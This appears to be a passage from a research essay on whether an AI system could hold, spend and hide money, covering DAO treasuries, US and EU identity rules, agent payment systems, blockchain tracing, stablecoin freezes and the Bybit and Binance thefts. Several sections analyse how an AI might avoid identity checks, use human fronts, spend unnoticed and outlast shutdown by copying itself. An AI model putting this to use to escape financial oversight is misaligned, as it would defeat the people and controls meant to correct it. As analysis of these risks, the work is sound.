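The DAO's treasury was public, so rival bidders knew its limit. Artnet News reports that the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin knew the DAO's maximum because the DAO had published it on its website. The DAO stopped bidding at $40 million, or $46.2 million with fees, and Griffin won with a bid of $41 million. To beat him at $42 million, the DAO would have needed about $48.5 million under the same fee schedule, which was roughly everything it had raised.

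The DAO's public budget may also have led Sotheby's to bring in the rival bidder, Griffin. Sotheby's had estimated the document at $15 million to $20 million, and a DAO visibly ready to pay $40 million could have scared off other bidders. The auction house therefore arranged for Griffin to guarantee a minimum bid in exchange for a share of its fees. His share was about $4.2 million, so after deducting it he paid about $3 million less than the DAO had offered.

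Keeping the group's balance secret would have made Griffin guess how much it could bid, but it might not have changed the result. Artnet News judged that he could have spent $145 million without noticing the difference. *Constructions for a private collective treasury?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests a contract that would tell only the auctioneer whether the group could meet the next bid. Sellers could look up an AI's balance before naming a price if it paid from a wallet they could identify, but not if it paid from a bank account.

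### How MakerDAO came to own bonds

MakerDAO, which renamed itself Sky in 2024, has done far more business outside the blockchain than ConstitutionDAO attempted. It issues a stablecoin, Dai, mostly as loans to people who lock up other cryptocurrency as security. Holders of its governance token, MKR, set the terms of these loans. In the early years the Maker Foundation hired developers and signed contracts for the project. In 2021 the foundation handed its remaining MKR to the DAO and announced it would dissolve. A separate foundation in Denmark kept the trademarks.

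The DAO then wanted to earn income from ordinary loans and bonds, but a smart contract can't sign a loan agreement or open an account with a broker. In July 2022 MKR holders approved a $100 million credit line for Huntingdon Valley Bank in Pennsylvania, using a Delaware trust set up to buy shares in the bank's loans. Later that year they put $500 million into US government and corporate bonds through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. An advisory firm, Monetalis, arranged the purchases, and the trust's documents required the people running it to follow MKR holders' votes.

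While the money was in Dai, the contract enforced the vote. Once someone had exchanged it for dollars and bought bonds, the trust legally owned them, and if its directors had ignored a vote, the remedy would have been a lawsuit. MakerDAO could delegate all this because it could afford lawyers and advisers, and because those lawyers and advisers were dealing with a known group of people. Holding bonds this way made MakerDAO depend on a few named individuals who could refuse an instruction or receive a court order.

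### DAOs without a legal form

A court may assign a legal form to a DAO that sets up no company or trust. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unlawful trading platform. The platform's founders had earlier transferred control of it from their company to the DAO's token holders. A federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue, and allowed the regulator to deliver the court papers through the DAO's help chat and online forum. The DAO never responded to the suit, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading.

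Ooki DAO was formerly called bZx DAO, and some users who lost money in a 2021 theft sued. In March 2023 another California judge let their negligence claim go ahead on the theory that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts. A judge made a similar ruling in November 2024 about Lido DAO, whose members oversee a service that earns income on ether. Lido's side had described it as autonomous software and not a legal entity. The judge thought it plausible that Lido was a partnership and that three investment firms active in its governance, including Andreessen Horowitz, were partners.

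None of these rulings followed a trial. Ooki DAO lost by default, and in the bZx and Lido cases the judges assumed at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Still, the rulings gave investors reason to worry that merely voting could leave them owing millions.

Wyoming has offered DAOs two ways to limit that risk. A 2021 statute lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC and recognises management by smart contract. As passed, it dissolved any DAO that went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. A 2024 statute created the *decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association* (DUNA), a legal person that shields its members from liability. A DUNA needs at least 100 members with a common non-profit purpose, and it may pay for work but not pay dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025. The proposal set aside UNI tokens worth $16.5 million, largely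 for taxes and legal defence, and appointed a firm to handle the filings.

An AI acting alone would fit badly into these legal forms. To form a DUNA, it would have to recruit a hundred people or companies. A court could not easily call it a partnership either, because a partnership takes at least two legal persons. The court would probably look for whoever launched or funded the program. If it found nobody, a supplier would have nobody to sue, so a sensible one would ask for payment in advance or decline the business. Delaware's proposal deals with this by requiring an owner.

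### When an AI makes the decisions

Human voting makes DAOs slow, which is a reason to expect an AI to spend faster. Keyrock calculates that 93 per cent of the money in its sample earns no income, and blames cautious voters more than a lack of tools. A program that needed no vote could move the money within seconds. But voters also sometimes reject bad proposals, and a delay is useful only if somebody is paying attention during it.

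So far AI systems have mostly had supporting roles. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter and tested it on more than 3,000 past proposals from major DAOs. Its choices closely matched the actual results. Most proposals that reach a vote pass, so this was a fairly easy test, and no money depended on the AI's answers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists treasury tasks that agents could take over within set permissions, such as paying suppliers and moving idle balances, and warns that a manipulated agent could move real assets quickly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) sketches a safer division of labour in which several agents would propose investments, others would stake their own money on judging the risks, and a last one would carry out only what the contract had accepted.

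A few projects claim to have gone further. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) lists ai16z, an investment DAO supposedly led by an agent modelled on the investor Marc Andreessen. The project is now called ElizaOS, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) lists it among projects that use agents to trade automatically. The total value of its token passed $2 billion in January 2025 and fell by more than 90 per cent within months. Those changes reflect buyers' hopes rather than how well an agent invested, and audited returns from such treasuries are hard to find.

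In March 2025 someone broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and got it to send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The blockchain processed the payment like any other. That autumn the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with no person approving the trades. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up by roughly 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model by 5 per cent. The other four had lost between 30 and 63 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and today's models are stronger, but it confirmed that a model can hold a balance and trade with it unsupervised.

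In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants to build on this with "Agentic DAOs", in which agents would govern shared funds. Xu concedes that today's agents still depend on people, and expects blockchains to end that dependence. In one example, an agent hires another to perform a computation. A contract holds the payment until it receives a mathematical proof that the work is done, so neither side needs a court.

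In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, though they think the combination is still at a very early stage and that researchers have yet to establish which threats are realistic. Xu's arrangement could work for purchases that a machine can verify, including computing, which is an important one. But a machine can't verify that a roof was repaired or a generator was delivered, so somebody has to go and look, and the contract has to rely on that person's report.

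## Identity checks before a payment

A smart contract will pay any address its rules allow, whoever controls that address. A US bank has to find out who its customer is before it opens an account, and software can't be the customer. An AI system with money in a crypto wallet therefore faces very different checks from one with money in a bank. Many purchases involve both a blockchain and a bank.

### What a bank must find out

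eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the US government's online text of the rule, lists what a bank must obtain before it opens an account: the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For Americans the number is a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. A company has no date of birth to give, but it must have a physical location.

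The bank must then verify these details within a reasonable time. It may check a passport, a driving licence or a company's certified articles of incorporation, and it may compare what the customer wrote with a credit agency's records. It needs only "a reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. If verification fails, the bank follows its own written procedures on whether to refuse or close the account and whether to report the customer to the authorities.

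A program may have a name, but it has no date of birth, home or taxpayer number. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for US bank examiners, when an agent opens an account for someone else, the bank must identify that other person, because they are the customer. The guidance was written with human agents in mind, but a bank that applied the same reasoning to software would ask for the details of whoever the software acts for. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that the models it tested had difficulty passing identity checks, though models have improved a great deal since.

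If the customer is a company, the bank must also collect the same four details for each owner of 25 per cent or more and for one individual who runs the company. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes this rule, which has been in force since 2018 and matches the terms Increase sets. The duty to name an individual who runs the company matters more when an AI manages it, because that duty applies even if nobody owns 25 per cent.

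The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that writes these rules, relaxed them slightly in February 2026. Banks no longer have to collect the owners' details again each time an existing customer opens another account. On 17 November FinCEN proposed to make this permanent and to let banks get the details from third parties, as long as the customer certifies them. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that the proposal would also tighten one rule, so that an owner could no longer give an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Under the proposal, a company would still have to name a human.

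### Owners the Treasury no longer asks about

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, briefly required most small American companies to tell FinCEN, a government agency, who owned and controlled them, whether or not they used a bank. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they need not name American owners.

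Sellers could never search FinCEN's database, so the exemption makes little difference to a supplier deciding whether to accept an order. It matters more to investigators, who may find no federal record of a company's owners if the company holds only cryptocurrency and never opens a bank account. The tax authority might still have a name from the company's application for an employer number.

### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

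US law treats most cryptocurrency exchanges as money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. FinCEN and four banking regulators explain in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (Federal Register, 2026) that money transmitters must verify an individual's identity for certain activity, but have less extensive customer identification duties than banks. In practice, the large exchanges ask nearly every customer for identity documents.

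Once an account is open, the *travel rule* requires a financial institution that sends $3,000 or more for a customer to pass information about the sender to the next institution in the chain. FinCEN has maintained since 2019 that the rule covers cryptocurrency sent through exchanges. A 2020 proposal would have lowered the threshold to $250 for transfers across borders, on the grounds that criminals were using smaller transactions. It would also have clarified how the rule applies to cryptocurrency, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026). The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew the proposal on 6 November 2026 because the industry had changed. The existing rule remains in force at $3,000.

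The GENIUS Act, a federal law signed in July 2025, will soon give stablecoin issuers duties closer to a bank's. It will take effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes the final rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued in October on matters such as reserves and redemption. But the rules on money laundering and customer identification were still proposals in early November.

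Under the money-laundering proposal, summarised in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issuers would have to report suspicious transactions, follow the travel rule, and be technically able to block and freeze transfers. The identification proposal, which followed in June, would require the same four details that banks collect. It would not accept a post-office box or a virtual office as a physical address, though a company run entirely by software might have only an address of that kind.

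The June proposal also defines who the customer is when an account is for someone or something that can't open one. If an individual opens an account for a child, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the individual is the customer. If a person opened an account for an AI to use, the issuer would, under this approach, record the person as the customer, though the regulators were not thinking of AI systems and a program might not count as a group.

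### Between the entry and the exit

Stablecoin issuers sell most of their coins to exchanges and other large firms, which pass them on to everyone else. Under the June proposal, an issuer would have to identify only those who deal with it directly. Someone who received the coins from a friend or spent them in a shop would not become the issuer's customer. The regulators considered requiring issuers to identify every holder in the world, but concluded that this would be nearly impossible.

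An earlier proposal would have required banks and exchanges to keep records of transactions above $3,000 with self-held wallets and report those above $10,000, adding together all transactions within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*. They would also have had to collect details about the people on the other side of these transactions, with whom they had no relationship. FinCEN withdrew the proposal on 5 October 2026 as part of the administration's deregulation (FinCEN, 2026).

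| Movement of money | Identity check in the United States |
|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | The bank identifies the customer and the people behind a company |
| Buying or selling cryptocurrency at an exchange | The exchange usually identifies the customer |
| Sending $3,000 or more between exchanges | The first exchange passes on the sender's details |
| Sending from an exchange to a self-held wallet | The exchange knows its own customer, but has no general duty to identify the wallet's holder |
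| Sending from one self-held wallet to another | None |
| Exchanging a stablecoin for dollars with its issuer | The issuer would identify the customer under the June 2026 proposal |

An AI system that earned stablecoins and spent them with sellers who accept them might never face an identity check. Its suppliers probably would, because they have to pay staff, rent and taxes in ordinary money. A supplier that exchanges a large amount of stablecoins for dollars must identify itself, and the exchange or bank may ask where the coins came from. A company selling $5 million of equipment therefore has a reason to find out who the buyer is before accepting the order.

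Since the end of 2024, crypto firms in the European Union have had to send details of both parties with every transfer, however small. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from their own self-held wallet, the firm must verify that the wallet is theirs. From 10 July 2027, a further regulation will forbid crypto firms to keep anonymous accounts and will cap cash payments to businesses at €10,000. Transfers between two self-held wallets will remain outside these checks in the EU too, because no firm is involved to carry them out.

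### How agents pay, and in whose name

Companies are building several systems to let agents pay, which differ mainly in how much a seller learns about the person behind the agent. The simplest is x402, which Coinbase released in 2025 and which doesn't require anyone to give a name. It is named after 402, the web error code reserved for "payment required". When an agent requests data from a server, the server replies with a price and an address. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats its request. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and sends the data.

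Coinbase added Agentic Wallets in February 2026. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* describes them as quick to set up and fund. Coinbase may know the developer who sets one up, but x402 does not pass the developer's identity to the seller.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the seller evidence that a person approved the purchase. The user signs a digital *mandate*. A user who is present signs for the exact basket and its price. Otherwise, the user signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200, and the agent may buy anything that meets them. The mandate by itself shows only what the holder of the signing key agreed to. AP2 works with cards as well as stablecoins, so if the user pays by card, a bank may have checked their identity when it issued the card.

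The card networks rely on a bank having already identified the cardholder, and they add checks on the companies that provide the agents. According to a legal alert republished on Mondaq, Visa requires a company offering agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user set and keep records of each transaction. Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* explains that Mastercard's Agent Pay issues a payment credential that works only for a particular agent, merchant and set of permissions. Anchorage, a federally chartered crypto bank, was one of Mastercard's partners when it launched a version for machines in June 2026.

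American law mostly treats the agent's payment as the customer's own. As the alert on Mondaq explains, a consumer who gives an agent account credentials is presumed to have authorised the transfers that follow, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer wanted. For business payments, a bank can generally hold the customer to an order if the bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. Banks may still restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards and accounts.

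In the UK, a payer usually has to prove their identity at the moment of payment with two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. They must also be told the amount and the recipient. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that an agent might comply if the user authenticates once and leaves it a reusable credential, or approves a list of merchants in advance. Both methods rely on a human passing the check first. Regulators have not yet settled whether that is enough when the agent later chooses what to buy.

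### Checking the agent as well as the customer

A bank that knows its customer may still not know whether the customer or a program is sending the payments. *Know-your-agent checks* are meant to establish which software is acting, for whom and within what limits. Anchorage describes a World Economic Forum framework from January 2026 in which a bank or seller would establish the agent's identity, tie the agent to a responsible person or organisation, confirm what it may do, and monitor what it does. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK took up the idea in July 2026. By Anchorage's account, the International Monetary Fund has urged regulators to move from knowing the customer to knowing the agent.

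The IMF's support does not settle whether such checks are needed, although Anchorage treats it as practically ending the debate. A passport belongs to one person for years, but a developer can copy an agent a thousand times or replace its model overnight. A key can show that a payment came from the same account as last week's, but not that the same program made it. For many purposes it may be enough to know who is responsible for the agent, which ordinary customer checks already aim to establish.

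The fourth part, monitoring, could add more. A bank that knows an account belongs to an agent could set a lower limit, or look for behaviour that would be odd in a program but ordinary in a person. Anchorage compares such a limit to an allowance and argues that the bank should enforce it, because someone could manipulate the agent into ignoring limits written into its instructions. Its chief executive, Nathan McCauley, says the bank would assess the agent as well as its owner.

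All these proposals would restrict an agent with no owner the most, because it could not be tied to anyone responsible. The restrictions would apply only at banks and sellers that took part. A website selling data through x402 has little reason to refuse a payment of a few cents unless the law requires it to.

### What agents have spent so far

The best available count of agent payments comes from Keyrock, a crypto trading firm. According to Anchorage, Keyrock counted roughly 176 million blockchain payments in a year, worth more than $73 million in total, with 98.6 per cent of that value in stablecoins. Anchorage also gives the average payment as about 31 cents, but dividing those totals gives about 41 cents. The smaller figure may cover a different set of payments.

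Either way, the payments are tiny. About three-quarters were below 30 cents, the fixed fee on a typical card payment, so paying by card would have more than doubled their cost. Anchorage says a stablecoin transfer on Solana, one of the cheaper blockchains, costs about a tenth of a cent. The average payment would have to be more than 7,000 times larger to reach the travel rule's threshold.

The count is also uncertain. A blockchain identifies payers only by address, so analysts have to decide which payments came from agents, and some of those payments may be developers testing their own products. FinTech Weekly reports that x402 had handled more than 50 million transactions by 9 March 2026, but doesn't name who counted them. Keyrock's total probably includes many of the same payments. Neither count covers payments that agents make with their owners' cards or bank accounts, which may well be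 most of what agents spend.

Anchorage cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than $15 trillion of business purchases will go through agents by 2028, about 200,000 times the sum Keyrock measured. But an agent can choose a supplier while the business using it pays the invoice in the usual way, so Gartner's forecast could prove right without agents holding any more money of their own.

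### A wallet without a bank account

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, argued in a post on 9 March 2026 that an AI agent can't open a bank account because it can't satisfy know-your-customer rules, but it can have a crypto wallet, which needs only a key. He expects that very soon more AI agents than humans will make transactions, and that the agents will use crypto. Anchorage agrees that an agent can hold a wallet but can't open a bank account. It concludes that agents need a bank to take responsibility for them. Coinbase sells wallets and Anchorage sells bank accounts, so each has a commercial reason for its conclusion.

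Armstrong is right about who can own a bank account, but his argument leaves out who can use one. Agents already operate accounts that people, such as Meow's customers, have opened for them. A wallet adds the ability to pay without a bank's permission, which is useful only with sellers who will take the agent's money.

Those sellers exist, and they mostly sell data, short bursts of computing and access to other software. They can deliver within a second of being paid and lose very little if a buyer is a criminal. Anchorage's example of a harder purchase is a $40,000 annual licence for a dataset. A company's risk committee would want to know who was spending the money, but a wallet's spending cap shows only how much the company could lose. Anchorage concedes that the newer payment controls may be enough for a $30 consumer purchase, without a special bank account.

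Sellers of more important goods have their own reasons to ask who the buyer is, even where no know-your-customer (KYC) rule covers them. A landlord wants to know whom to sue if the tenant damages the building. A manufacturer that takes a deposit on custom equipment wants to know who will pay the rest. US sanctions apply to every American seller, so a large order from an unknown buyer carries legal as well as commercial risk. Some cloud providers also ask who a customer is before renting out large amounts of computing power.

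This reply doesn't show that an AI could never buy such things, because the named customer can be a person or company working with it. In the bookkeeping formula, c is zero for those goods until somebody agrees to be the customer, and afterwards it depends on how far that customer will follow the AI's instructions. It is harder to judge how easily an AI could find such a person. An owner who wants the AI to spend money will readily supply a name. A stranger would have to take on the debts and the tax bill and answer the bank's questions, and could be prosecuted for lying about who was in charge.

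## Tracing, freezing and recovering money after a payment

A person who lies to a bank about who controls an account may still get the account, but the bank then watches how the money moves. Investigators can also examine a payment months or years later. An AI system that has already bought something could therefore lose the rest of its money, or expose the person who let it use their name.

### How investigators follow a payment

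Banks run software that compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and with known patterns of crime, and their staff review what it flags. In the US, a bank that suspects money laundering in transactions totalling $5,000 or more must send FinCEN a *suspicious-activity report*, normally within 30 days, without telling the customer. Police and prosecutors can search these reports, then use a subpoena to get the account's statements and identity documents.

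Financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. When the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks for a 2018 study, the median bank had heard back from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports. The useful share is probably higher, since investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that wrote it, and the banks had an interest in showing that the reporting requirement was wasteful.

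Anyone can see the amount, time and addresses of every payment on a public blockchain without a subpoena. The ledger doesn't record names, and one owner may use thousands of addresses. Investigators therefore have to work out which addresses belong to the same owner and then connect one of them to a person or company.

The usual way of grouping Bitcoin addresses by owner goes back to *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, a 2013 paper by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues. A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the key to each. If one payment spends from addresses A and B, the same owner probably controls both. If a later payment spends from B and C, that owner probably controls all three. Bitcoin's inventor had noticed this in 2008, and Meiklejohn's team added a rule for recognising the new address to which a payer's software sends the change.

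The team then made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services. Each transaction revealed an address that belonged to a known business, and the team used the grouping rules to link many more addresses to that business. When stolen coins reached an exchange, the researchers could see which one, and the police could ask that exchange for the customer's name. The rules sometimes group addresses wrongly, because a payment may combine several people's money. Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account, so analysts have to rely on other patterns to trace money on it.

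If an AI earned its coins and never used an exchange, investigators might have no exchange customer to identify. They could still trace its payments to the companies it had paid, and a cloud provider among them could switch off the machine the AI was running on.

### Freezes, seizures and refunds

Bank payments are comparatively easy to stop if someone reports them quickly. In 2023 an FBI team tried to halt about 3,000 fraudulent transfers worth $758 million, and banks put a hold on 71 per cent of the money. Cardholders can also dispute a charge after the seller has been paid, so an account's owner may be able to reverse some of an AI agent's purchases.

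A cryptocurrency exchange can refuse a deposit from a suspect address or lock the customer's account. A stablecoin issuer can add an address to a blacklist in the token's contract, which then rejects any transfer from that address. A court can order a seizure, but to take bitcoin or ether from a self-held wallet, the authorities also need the key.

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, explains that Tether freezes addresses at the request of police, often before formal proceedings begin. Tether also freezes wallets that the US Treasury has sanctioned, and sometimes acts on its own analysis of the blockchain. An AI could not contest a freeze itself, and a person or company that did so for it might have to explain where the money came from.

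Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. The total has grown fast from the $4.4 billion Tether reported in April 2026. Tether has returned about 1.2 billion to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens to replace the frozen ones. A freeze immediately stops the holder from spending the tokens, even if the victim waits years for a refund.

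Other counts are smaller and probably overlap with Tether's. ForkLog reports that, according to the analytics firm Elliptic, stablecoin issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets holding about $2.5 billion by the end of 2025. T3, a joint unit of Tether, the TRON blockchain and the analytics firm TRM Labs, has frozen more than $450 million since 2024, according to Unlock Blockchain.

### The Bybit theft

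On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Outside analysts quickly linked it to North Korea's Lazarus group, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. Five days after the theft, the FBI formally blamed North Korean hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), listed about 50 addresses and asked companies to block money coming from them. By then the thieves had spread some of the stolen money across thousands of other addresses.

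Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published updates on where the money was. ForkLog reported his figures for 4 March, 20 March and 21 April.

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

Zhou valued the whole sum at $1.4 billion, so about $54 million had been frozen after two months. The share that investigators could not trace fell in March, presumably because they found some of the money again, and then rose. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit's $1.5 Billion Hack* later cited a figure of more than $868 million from Bybit's own bounty site.

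Investigators knew within a week that North Korea was behind the Bybit theft, and for two months they could see where most of the money was, but they stopped less than 4 per cent of it. Neither ether nor bitcoin has an issuer who can freeze it, and by 4 March the thieves had converted 83 per cent of the ether into bitcoin. Few AI systems would have a government's hackers to help them, so the theft is better evidence of the limits of tracing than of what an AI could get away with. The figures also don't show how much of the money North Korea managed to spend.

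### The Binance theft

According to the FBI, the same North Korean group took even more from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* gives TRM Labs' figure of $6.36 billion, most of which left in about 20 minutes. This time a large part was in stablecoins, and Tether, Circle and two smaller issuers froze about $2.67 billion. Other freezes brought the total to roughly $2.7 billion, more than 40 per cent of what the hackers took. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin when TRM made its assessment.

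Accounts differ on how quickly the money was frozen. Tether claims it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), a blog post that draws on TRM, reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main transfers and that Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. In both accounts, the response was far faster than any court's. But everyone knew that something was wrong at Binance, which would not be true if an AI were quietly paying its suppliers.

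When the government seeks to forfeit frozen tokens, a judge decides who has a legitimate claim to them. AP's *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports that by 12 November the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. On 23 November the department filed to forfeit over $1.1 billion, according to its *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Binance has meanwhile used profits and emergency funds to cover its customers' losses, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*.

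### Whether anyone can disable a wallet

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing and keep running after their developers lose interest. It argues that such a system would need a crypto wallet, because wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) also argues that crypto accounts generally can't be frozen and that nobody can reverse a payment, so an agent's harmful transactions may be impossible to stop.

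This is nearly right for ether and bitcoin in a self-held wallet. Ethereum's users did reverse the theft from The DAO in 2016. After the Binance theft, a council with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether. Both were responses to exceptional thefts, and most of the ether taken from Bybit and Binance could not be recovered.

The claim is misleading for stablecoins. The owner of a blacklisted wallet can still sign a payment, but the stablecoins in the wallet won't move. Stablecoins made up nearly all the value in Keyrock's count of agent payments, so a company can freeze most of what agents are known to spend on blockchains.

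Marino and Juels concede that issuers can freeze stablecoins and that exchanges can also exert control. They reply that launderers still use stablecoins, which suggests that the power to freeze them has limits. An issuer has to know which wallet to freeze, so an AI that nobody suspects can spend its stablecoins freely. If the AI held ether instead, no issuer could freeze the money, but a fall in ether's price could wipe out much of it, and fewer sellers would accept it.

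An AI may also be worse off because payments are final. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. A bank might have been able to recall a transfer like that.

Qu and colleagues point out that until an agent can copy itself to new machines, whoever hosts it can shut it down, however much money it has. They think an agent could survive shutdowns if it started copies faster than others could remove them. But it would have to pay for each new machine, and each payment would give a bank, a hosting company or an investigator another chance to notice it.

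### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

An issuer's blacklist works because a company controls the token. The courts later had to consider a case with no such company, Tornado Cash, which the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2022. It was a *mixer*, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pooled many users' coins, which made it harder to tell who had paid whom. The Treasury estimated that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, and named North Korean hackers among them. In 2020 its developers had given up the power to change the main contracts, so nobody could switch them off.

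Six users sued the Treasury with Coinbase's support. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. A federal judge in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. It held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. The judges acknowledged the harm that mixers can do, but thought Congress would have to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

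However, a Dutch court convicted one of the code's developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

The appeals court's reasoning would give an AI little protection because an AI agent, unlike Tornado Cash's contracts, is normally somebody's property, and so is the money it controls. The ruling also did not limit what stablecoin issuers could do. When the Treasury announced the sanctions, Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin held in the contracts. The contracts kept running but could no longer pay out those tokens.

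### How much criminal money the controls stop

The best-known estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which calculated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion through the financial system in 2009. It estimated that authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2 per cent of such money, which would be about $3 billion. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) gives a lower rate of 0.1 per cent, based on about $3 billion in yearly recoveries and $3 trillion in criminal income. It also estimates that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, about a hundred times what authorities recover.

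Both rates depend heavily on estimates of total criminal income, which nobody can observe. Much of the difference between 0.2 and 0.1 per cent comes from Pol's larger guess at that income. The amount seized is uncertain too, because many countries publish poor records of it. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities froze 2.2 per cent of criminal profits and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent, which is several times the UN's global rate but still very little.

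A low seizure rate also doesn't prove that the controls achieve nothing. It leaves out criminals who gave up, the fees others paid to launderers, and people convicted with the help of bank records. Pol's critics have a good point, though these benefits are hard to measure and could be small. Even if the true rate were ten times the UN's estimate, 98 per cent of the money would escape seizure.

This is the strongest evidence that tracing alone would not stop a rich AI. It may apply less well to an AI because criminal organisations have people who can open accounts, carry cash and run shops, and an AI would have to recruit such people or do without them. But nobody would have much reason to report an AI that spent its owner's money on ordinary goods.

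### What Arizona is investigating

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, disclosed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that her office is looking into whether someone is continuing to break state law. She declined to name the other companies or the banks, and nobody has been charged.

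According to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026), no public information explains what the agents did inside the banks or mentions affected customers. Outages at several American banks the week before had added to fears of an attack by AI agents, but no one had disclosed such an attack. The case is therefore not yet evidence that an AI has moved money out of a bank or tried to.

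The NDTV report also cites a Reuters finding from a month earlier that major US banks were blocking other companies' AI agents from operating inside customers' accounts and making transactions. For an AI with a willing owner, these blocks may matter more than the investigation does. Smaller providers such as Meow welcome agents, but an owner whose money is at a large bank may have to make the payments personally.

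### The risk from a hundred payments

Even a small chance of detection can add up. Suppose each payment has a probability *p* that someone notices it and connects it with the AI, and suppose that the payments are independent, so that the fate of one does not affect the next. All *n* payments escape notice with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of occurring with each payment, independently of the others, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 payments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance passes one half at the 69th payment.

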